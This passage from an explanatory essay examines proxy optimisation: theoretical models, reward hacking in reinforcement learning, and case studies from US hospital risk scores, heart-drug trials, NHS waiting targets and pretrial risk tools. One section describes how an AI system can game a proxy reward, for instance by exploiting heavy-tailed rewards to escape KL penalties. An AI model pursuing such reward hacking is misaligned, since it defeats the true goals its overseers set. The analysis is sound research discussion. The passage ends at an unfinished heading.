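The best of these has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising $x$ drives $y$ to 0. Then $2^y = 1$, so $2^x$ can be at most 19, which gives $x \approx 4.25$ and a true utility of 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The damage an optimiser does depends heavily on how far the neglected things can fall, and the theorem guarantees harm only if the lowest possible value of $y$ is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, for example, the system would push it there to raise $x$ from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would drop to about −5.7.

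The other objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and so any view on which things can only get so bad. For example, $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$ ranks all states in the same order as $x + y$ but always lies between 0 and 1. Pushing $x$ as high as possible is equally misguided under either function, but compactness fails for the bounded one. This objection seems right if the theorem is supposed to explain ordinary failures of proxies. It is less damaging to the theorem as stated, which concerns unlimited harm, because a utility function with a lower limit rules out such harm by definition.

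Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest value today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than today.

Together with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state has plenty of both features. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2) because that starting point is so far below what is possible that even a lopsided improvement helps.

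Neth also defines two losses. The ideal loss is the utility of the best feasible outcome minus the utility of the outcome that maximises the proxy, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This is the most that a way to measure and pursue true utility instead could be worth. The actual loss is today's utility minus the utility of the outcome that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2).

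Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. Under the theorem, the omitted features will fall to their lowest possible level, and Actual Balance is the condition that this would be worse than today. The condition is useful because people can often judge whether it holds without measuring the feature precisely. A manager may not know how often a help line solves callers' problems, but can be confident that a line that never solved any would be worse than the present one, however short its calls.

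The model assumes that every feature competes for the same resources, which limits how far this reasoning applies. Better training for agents, for example, might make calls both shorter and more helpful. The results also describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and few organisations push a single number to its limit. A proxy can do a lot of good while there are still unused resources. Starting from (2, 2), the system can raise $x$ to 4 without changing $y$, since 16 + 4 = 20. True utility rises from 4 to 6 before the system starts sacrificing beauty.

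### Paying for one task out of several

The same problem arises in the economics of pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, for example because the worker's time is limited. A bonus for a measured task therefore leads the worker to do more of that task and less of the others.

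The best bonus for a measured task can be zero if the job also includes an essential task that isn't measured, and the worker would do a reasonable amount of both for a fixed wage. This holds even if the employer can measure the rewarded task perfectly. For example, a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which tests don't measure. If effort on one task makes the other easier, however, a bonus can improve both. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to some people on strong bonuses and the rest to others on a fixed wage.

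The case for a weak bonus relies on teachers having other motives, since those on a fixed wage usually still teach out of interest or professional pride. An algorithm like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's has no such motives, so it does nothing without a reward. Its designers have to improve the proxy or restrict how far the algorithm can pursue it.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) set the most demanding standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to earn as much reward as possible. They call a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

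Almost no proxy meets this standard. If the system can choose any policy, including ones that pick actions at random with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. With Neth's two features, for example, if the proxy counts only $x$ and people value $x + y$, any change that adds 1 to $x$ and takes 2 from $y$ raises the proxy and lowers true utility. A system with enough freedom can usually find such a change unless the two measures agree completely.

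Limiting the options makes the standard easier to meet. A help line that chooses among three scripts needs only a proxy that ranks those three correctly. A hackable proxy isn't necessarily harmful, because a proxy counts as hackable if a bad change exists, even if the system never finds it.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. Because the correlation was established only in those situations, they propose penalising the system for straying from them, a kind of penalty statisticians call regularisation.

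Developers of language models usually penalise differences in the system's actions. Kwa and colleagues note that Laidlaw's group showed this can be ineffective and proposed penalising differences in the states the system visits instead. For example, turning the steering wheel slightly too far is a small change in action, but it can leave the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip.

How the penalty measures a difference matters too. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities $P$ and the old ones $Q$,

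$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a system raises the probability of a very rare behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is about 0.006, barely more than the 0.005 for shifting an even choice between two ordinary actions to 55–45. If the rare behaviour has an enormous proxy reward, the system can collect it with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Laidlaw's group favours the chi-squared divergence, which sums $(P-Q)^2/Q$, where $Q$ is the original probability and $P$ the new one. It is about 1 for the change in the rare behaviour and 0.01 for the ordinary shift, a hundredfold difference.

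Penalising departures from existing practice discourages large improvements as well as harmful surprises, so it is a poor choice where people are complaining about existing practice.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Another remedy is to stop treating the proxy as fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people replace it at regular intervals, according to what matters most at the time. They define the sensitivity of a feature as

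$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is how much true utility people gain per unit of resources spent on that feature. In Neth's example, after the system has moved from (2, 2) to (4, 2), a unit of resources spent on $y$ yields four times as much utility as one spent on $x$. This is the moment to switch the proxy from happiness to beauty.

True utility rises if people always choose the most sensitive features for the proxy and update it often enough to keep up with the system, provided the system doesn't waste resources. A wasteful system might wreck an omitted feature for a negligible gain, so the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's strongest result is that the process converges on the best feasible state if each new proxy covers the most and the least sensitive features and the system also holds all the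 others constant.

Neth replies that to find the sensitivities, people would have to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true utility, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires people to know only whether true utility is going up or down.

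Measuring people's experience repeatedly can often show this, but the rule can still fail. Harm may appear only years after the change that caused it, and things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Someone also has to be able to stop the system, which can be difficult with legal or institutional targets as well as machines.

### When the right objective is the wrong one to train on

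Even when people know their trade-offs and can write them down precisely, putting those trade-offs into the objective function may not be the best way to serve people. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design*, using models that classify images. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray can be fatal, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so doctors might regard a miss as 99 times as bad. The usual approach is then to train the model with a penalty that gives pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of others.

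The alternative is to train with equal weights, so that the model learns ordinary probabilities, and apply the doctors' trade-off afterwards. In the simplest case, with only two possible diagnoses, an ordinary probability of pneumonia $q$ becomes

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with adjusting afterwards on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained each model five times and judged the results by the weighted penalty, which reflects what the doctors want. Adjusting afterwards had a lower average penalty in all seven comparisons. For pneumonia, the average was 0.749, against 0.805 for weighted training, a reduction of 7%. The reductions ranged from 1.4% for another lung finding to 27% when the heavily weighted class was photographs of cats.

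Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn what distinguishes the images as well as choose an answer. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. By the formula above, an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a weighted prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% chance, 99%. These predictions are so close that learning to tell such X-rays apart reduces the penalty very little. With equal weights, the predictions are 10% and 50%, so learning to tell them apart reduces the penalty much more.

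The gains were smaller for the final yes-or-no decisions, because many changes in probability don't change the answer. For pneumonia, a score for correct decisions that used the same weights rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but for two other chest findings it didn't change on average. The trade-off still has to be included at some stage, since models trained with equal weights and left unadjusted did significantly worse on the weighted measures than models with weighted training. Adjusting after training also lets doctors change their minds about how bad a missed case is without retraining the model.

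## What happens to patients when costs, test readings and waiting times stand in for health?

Hospitals routinely record what patients cost, what their scans show and how long they wait, so people often use these figures to measure health. Researchers have checked several of them against what happened to the patients. A cost score and an X-ray grade were inaccurate for Black patients from the start, although nobody was manipulating either. A heart reading predicted death well until doctors gave patients drugs to improve the reading. A waiting-time target distorted medical decisions but probably still saved lives.

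### Finding the sick by predicting their bills

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Nurses coordinate these patients' care, and the patients get extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the people who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

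The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in that year. At the large academic hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

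Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more on average, insurers already have the data, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The algorithm would also have passed an audit that checked only its cost predictions, which were accurate for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

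Obermeyer and colleagues had both medical records and bills for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

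Averages for the whole sample help explain how the algorithm could predict costs accurately but misjudge illness. Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Less of the spending on their care went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or away from work, lower trust in doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

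This is a difference between groups, and because the hospital ranks everyone on a single list, it also produces ranking errors. The choice of label caused the difference, so better training would not have helped.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gap. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real programme could not have matched that figure exactly, because it would have had to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have.

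### The same data with a different label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same information and method, again without race, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the top 3% of patients by each model's score, in the third of the data held out of training.

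| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last, though a developer comparing the models on accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

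Total cost looks like a poor label even for a health system that only wants to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management reduces some spending, mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, but increases spending on primary care and help at home. Such a health system should therefore have predicted avoidable costs.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors mostly saw patients the algorithm had already flagged, so they seldom saw the sick people it had missed.

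Chronic conditions are also a proxy, because they enter the record only after somebody diagnoses them. People who see doctors less often probably have more illness than their records show. If so, the new label would still understate the needs of Black patients, though by less than costs do. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is what the health system most needs to know. A care coordinator may prevent a stroke in a patient with three conditions but be unable to help a patient with ten. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and testing this would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

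### After the cost study

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

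It is unclear how many health systems have changed their label since. The study did not name the product, and according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the top American health insurers declined to comment on it. Other developers also had an incentive to keep cost as the label. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. In the table above, the model that predicted chronic conditions captured 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a developer who switched to the better label would probably have ranked lower in that comparison.

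Seven years after the study, using cost as a stand-in for need is still a standard cautionary example. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that ethics committees should check whether a study's target and labels are right before asking whether its model is fair.

### Knee pain that radiologists could not see

The better label in the cost study still came from medical records. In a 2021 study of knee pain, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, instead trained a model on what patients themselves reported.

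Osteoarthritis wears away the knee joint, and radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients even when their X-rays get the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation. Another is that their knees have more damage that the grade doesn't measure. The grading system dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British patients. The right treatment depends on which explanation is correct, because surgery and physiotherapy help only with problems in the knee.

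The team used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The participants had also filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, which scores each knee from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The team trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray, using 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 participants, and tested it on the remaining 1,295.

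To find how much of the racial gap each measure accounted for, the team fitted the equation

$$\text{pain score} = a + b\,G + c\,S,$$

where $G$ is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and $S$ is a measure of damage to the knee. The size of $b$ is the gap that remains between patients with equally damaged knees. With no measure of damage in the equation, the gap was 10.6 points. Using the radiologists' grade for $S$ reduced it to 9.7, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap. Using the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1, which is 43% of the gap. For patients with lower incomes, the grade accounted for 16% of their gap with other patients and the network for 32%. For patients without a college degree, the figures were 8% and 30%.

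The team found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that it was not simply recognising Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for them. I find it more convincing that a network retrained without any Black patients, which could not have learned to associate them with pain, still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The network could therefore learn about some of the damage the grade missed from other patients' knees, but it learned more when the data included Black patients.

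Black patients have more pain than other patients with the same grade from radiologists. As with the cost label, the grade was flawed from the beginning, without anyone trying to raise or lower it.

### A pain report is a measurement too

Neither measure is a good guide to an individual's pain. The grade accounted for 10% of the variation in pain between knees, and the network accounted for 16%. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), which used more than 50,000 X-rays from the same source, also stresses that factors outside the knee affect how patients perceive pain. A doctor who told a patient that her knee couldn't hurt because the network had given it a good score would be repeating the radiologists' mistake.

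Pain reports, like any questionnaire, also depend on how people use the scale. Suppose Black patients gave answers five points lower than white patients with the same pain. This would widen the gap at every level of damage, but the network's only input is the X-ray, so the extra five points should mostly end up in the part of the gap it can't explain. That makes the 43% fairly robust. The remaining 57% could come from stress and other causes outside the knee, from damage that X-rays don't pick up, or from differences in how people use the scale, and the study can't separate these.

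The choice of measure could affect who gets an operation, because patients with worse grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. In the study, 11% of Black patients' knees had both severe pain and a severe grade, which made them likely candidates for surgery. When the team replaced the grade with the network's prediction, and counted the same total number of knees as severe, the figure rose to 22%. The proportion of Black patients' knees that had severe pain but were not counted as severe fell from 51% to 40%.

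These figures come from a calculation, and the team had no data on how surgeons would use the predictions or whether the newly eligible patients would do well after an operation. The team also could not identify what the network was detecting in the images, which would matter to a surgeon deciding what to remove. One advantage over asking patients directly is that the trained network needs no pain report, so patients who hope for surgery can't improve their chances by exaggerating.

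### Treating a warning sign

After a heart attack, people who have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Irregular rhythms predicted death from heart disease even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped. Several drugs reduced the extra beats, so doctors often prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths.

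Nobody had properly tested that hope. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle it, according to Wiki Journal Club. A pilot study of 500 patients, which finished in 1986, compared four drugs with a placebo. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, calls the pilot's results encouraging but adds that it could not detect an effect on deaths. If each group had about 100 patients, the death rates later found in the full trial would have meant about eight deaths on a drug and three or four on the placebo, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

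The full trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, began enrolling patients in 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom it did entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded, as measured by heart readings, in everyone in that comparison.

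In 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent, and these made up about two-thirds of all the deaths.

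Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients started with only a moderate risk of such a death. That moderate risk also means the drugs could help them less, so a small added danger could outweigh the benefit.

The extra beats predicted risk well but were a bad target for treatment, possibly because they are partly a symptom of a damaged heart, and a drug can remove them without repairing the damage. The drugs must also have done some harm that the reading didn't capture, because the patients who took them died at a higher rate than the others. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is a causal failure. It takes the form of divergence over time, since the reading improved while survival got worse. Optimisation caused it, in the sense that the reading tracked risk until doctors began choosing drugs for their effect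 on it. Nobody cheated, and measuring heartbeats more carefully would not have exposed the problem.

Asking the patients would not have exposed the harm either. Their extra beats caused few or no symptoms, so they had little to report when the beats stopped, and those who died could not answer a questionnaire. Exposing the harm required comparing deaths among treated and untreated patients. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress their extra beats.

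### Four hours in the emergency department

In 2004 the English health service began to require hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. If $w_i$ is the time in hours that patient $i$ spends in the department, the hospital's score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[w_i \le 4],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a patient who leaves in time and 0 for a patient who doesn't. Suppose one bed is free and two patients need it, one who has been waiting for 3 hours 50 minutes and another who has been waiting for nine hours. Giving the bed to the first patient raises the score, and giving it to the second does nothing for it. How ill they are doesn't enter the formula.

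Hospitals had strong reasons to meet the waiting-time target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) report in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that managers lost their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, when the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Computer systems tracked each patient's time and alerted staff as the limit approached. A medical student complained that patients' names lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

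According to The Independent's *Revealed*, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that nearly a quarter of all admissions from emergency departments took place in the ten minutes before the four-hour deadline. If admissions were spread evenly over that time, about 4% would fall in any ten minutes. The auditors also named the target as one of the main reasons for a rise in short emergency stays.

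Staff who hurry to finish on time also produce a spike at the deadline, so a spike doesn't prove that anyone cheated. More tellingly, Gruber and colleagues found that the target led doctors to admit more patients to hospital, but the additional admissions involved hardly any further treatment. Doctors seem to have admitted these patients mainly to end their recorded waiting time. The extra admissions raised what the government paid hospitals for inpatient care by roughly 5%.

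Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, two scholars of public administration, gave the best-known account of such gaming in 2006. They described, for example, hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. This is worse than a needless admission, since the patient waits just as long and the ambulance can't answer another call.

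### Why the target probably saved lives

Boyle and Higginson, defending the target in a debate reported by Medical Xpress (2017), said that departments had often been full before it was introduced, with long waits and poor care, and that there was "no doubt" it had reduced waiting times. Their account is hard to check because nobody systematically collected waiting times before 2004. The target also applied to every hospital in England at once, so there were no English hospitals without it for comparison.

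Gruber and colleagues used the spike to get around this. Away from the four-hour mark, the number of patients leaving at each moment follows a fairly smooth curve. Extending that curve through the period around the deadline gives an estimate of how long patients would have stayed without the target. The difference between the estimated curve and the real one shows how many patients left sooner, and by how much. On average, the target shortened stays by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left 59 minutes earlier.

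They then compared deaths among the affected patients with the number expected for the same mix of patients without the target. Deaths were 14% lower within 30 days and 3% lower within a year. The percentage shrank mostly because more people die over a whole year than in 30 days. The number of lives saved fell only slightly.

The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were not unusually healthy or sick. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in patients' recorded characteristics, but doctors can see things that records leave out, so the assumption could be wrong. The estimate may also be too low for the policy as a whole, because it leaves out any benefit from the tracking systems and other lasting changes that hospitals made in response to the target.

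Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved lives. To find out which, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The reductions in waiting and deaths both varied with how ill patients were, while the increase in admissions did not. The increase in admissions varied with how crowded the hospital was when patients arrived, but the reductions in waiting and deaths hardly did. This pattern suggests that the shorter waits saved lives. In a summary on VoxEU, the economists acknowledge that these comparisons don't establish causes.

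Their conclusion fits a study of more than five million patients in England, reported by Medical Xpress (2022), which linked waits of more than five hours before admission to a higher risk of death. The study estimated one extra death for every 82 patients admitted after six to eight hours. Some of that link could arise because it is harder to find beds for frail patients, so an estimate based on the deadline is useful.

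The critics were right that the target distorted decisions, and the cause was the pressure to optimise for it. But the student's complaint and the auditors' figures could not show that patients were worse off overall. Waiting time was a crude proxy for good care, but the two were connected, so pressure to shorten waits also led to some improvement in care. If officials had judged the policy only by the amount of gaming, they would have abolished a policy that was probably saving lives.

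### The target and very long waits in 2025 and 2026

The health service last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the score fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. These averages include walk-in centres for minor injuries, which deal with nearly everyone in time. In major emergency departments, which treat the most urgent cases, only 60.9% of patients left within four hours in 2025–26.

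About 10% of patients in 2025–26 spent 12 hours or more in the emergency department, up from around 3% before the pandemic. The auditors estimate that 1.2 million patients waited between 12 and 24 hours in 2025, and more than 500,000 waited longer. An Office for National Statistics analysis that the auditors cite found that people who wait at least 12 hours are twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who wait two hours. In May 2026, an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in emergency department corridors over any 24-hour period.

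The four-hour score and these waits have both become much worse, so they have not strictly diverged. But the score counts a stay of five hours and a stay of 25 hours as the same failure. This hardly mattered when nearly everyone left on time. Now that a quarter of patients stay longer than four hours, much of the suffering occurs beyond that point, where the score doesn't measure how long they stay.

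That weakness was part of the initial design, but a shortage of free beds better explains why the long waits grew. Hospitals filled 92% of their beds on average in 2025–26, above the 85% that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine considers safe. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of the days people spent in hospital beds. An emergency department can't move patients into occupied beds, so stronger incentives for its staff would probably produce more gaming and little improvement.

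Officials have responded with easier targets. The interim goal for March 2026 was 78%, and the service reached 77.1% that month. A single-month goal gives hospitals an incentive to concentrate on that month. The next goal, 85% by 2028–29, is a yearly average, which removes that incentive. In 2025 NHS England, which runs the service, also set its first numerical limit on the longest waits. No more than 10% of patients should wait 12 hours or more. The service met this limit in 2025–26, although the share of patients waiting that long was about three times as high as before the pandemic.

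The choice of figure can still make the same performance look very different. The headline achievement in NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) is that 5,462,182 patients left within four hours between June and August, the most ever for a summer. That number can rise just because more people fall ill. Visits also reached a record 7,268,445, so only 75% were completed within four hours and 1.8 million took longer. Church's *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (2026), for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, reported that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October, before winter had begun, compared with a 2025 average of roughly 140,000 a month.

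NHS England also points to a rise in patient satisfaction with emergency departments in 2025. This evidence is relevant but limited. The main national survey of emergency patients collects about 46,000 responses every two years, and the auditors found that beyond such surveys NHS England doesn't regularly ask patients about their experience. They recommend that it do so and use the answers when it judges performance. NHS England calls for zero tolerance of waits over 24 hours in its documents, but it leaves those waits out of its routine national reporting and has doubts about the quality of the data.

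## In criminal courts, how far are arrests, missed hearings and closed cases from crime and justice?

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law presumes the defendant is innocent, so jail should be for people likely to flee or commit another crime. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores to help with such decisions. The scores have the same weakness as the hospital cost score. They predict arrests and missed hearings because courts record those, while nobody has a full record of who offended.

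### How a risk score is built

The Public Safety Assessment, a common tool, estimates the chances of three outcomes: a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Its developers considered about 750,000 past cases and hundreds of factors, including drug use, mental health and employment, according to Stanford Law School (2019). They kept nine, which cover the defendant's age, the current charge and past dealings with the courts. Each factor earns points according to how strongly it went with the outcome in the old cases. The raw score is the sum

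$$S=\sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the defendant's value on factor $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives a separate list of factors for each outcome. A pending charge counts towards all three scores. A hearing missed in the past two years raises both the score for missing another hearing and the score for a new arrest. The tool converts these two scores to a scale from 1 to 6 and turns the third into a yes-or-no warning of violence. It doesn't use race, ethnicity or geography.

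The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), an earlier formula sheet, called the second outcome "new criminal activity". Later documents use the more accurate "new criminal arrest". Courts use similar tools at sentencing, and prisons and parole boards use them too. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the best model in Britain predicts re-arrest over a year or two with just under 70% accuracy, which is not impressive when re-arrest is so common.

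Decision dependency affects all these tools. A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a crime outside, so developers can check the tools' predictions only for defendants whom judges released.

### Equal offending, unequal scores

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, including 200 offenders, but police patrol one group's neighbourhoods much more heavily. For simplicity, suppose also that police never arrest an innocent person.

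| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Share of offenders arrested | 50% | 25% |
| People arrested | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded rate | 10% | 5% |
| Offenders among people not arrested | 100 of 900 (11%) | 150 of 950 (16%) |

A model that predicts arrests perfectly on average will give the first group twice the risk of the second, even though the two groups offend equally. An audit against arrest records would find nothing wrong. Leaving group membership out of the model may not help much, because other inputs, such as past arrests and convictions, reflect the same difference.

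In the best-known argument about fairness in these scores, both sides measured errors against recorded outcomes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants with no recorded re-offence, the tool had wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. Critics replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were re-arrested at similar rates. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score can't generally satisfy both standards when the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than the other. In the example above, the groups offend at the same rate but their recorded rates differ, so the conflict would come entirely from the label. Even *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, which uses the Florida data to illustrate a test for bad proxies, calls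 re-arrest a debatable choice.

Adding more information to a risk model can make it worse at predicting crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* considers two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Suppose each has two arrests, and police make an arrest for half of all offences in the heavily policed area and a quarter elsewhere. The person in the heavily policed area has then probably committed about four offences, and the other about eight. Past behaviour is only a rough guide to future behaviour, so their future offending will probably differ less, say three offences for the first person and four for the second. The first person can still expect more arrests, 1.5 compared with 1. A model that uses the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and offending worse.

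The paper's rule is to drop a factor if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can calculate the first relationship from their data, but they have to make assumptions about the second. Leaving geography out of the Public Safety Assessment may therefore be a strength, even if it makes the tool somewhat less accurate at predicting arrests.

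Policing seems to be unequal for some crimes. In a national survey, Black and Hispanic men who admitted to drug offences or drink-driving were more likely to have been arrested than white men who admitted the same offences. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used such surveys to estimate how many offences the police had missed. They added these estimated offences to the records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores for each person.

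On the Public Safety Assessment's score for a new arrest, Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex and similar age and arrest record, by 1.1% of the scale's range. When Zilka and colleagues matched people on estimated offences instead of arrest records, the gap was 7.1%, or about a third of a point on the six-point scale. That would change some decisions but probably not most. Across the four scores, the gap grew from 0.5–2.8% to about 4.5–11%. The estimates apply national arrest rates to one county and rely on assumptions about who committed the undetected offences. They are mainly useful for showing how much an audit can miss when it compares people with equal arrest records.

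### Are violent arrests a better label?

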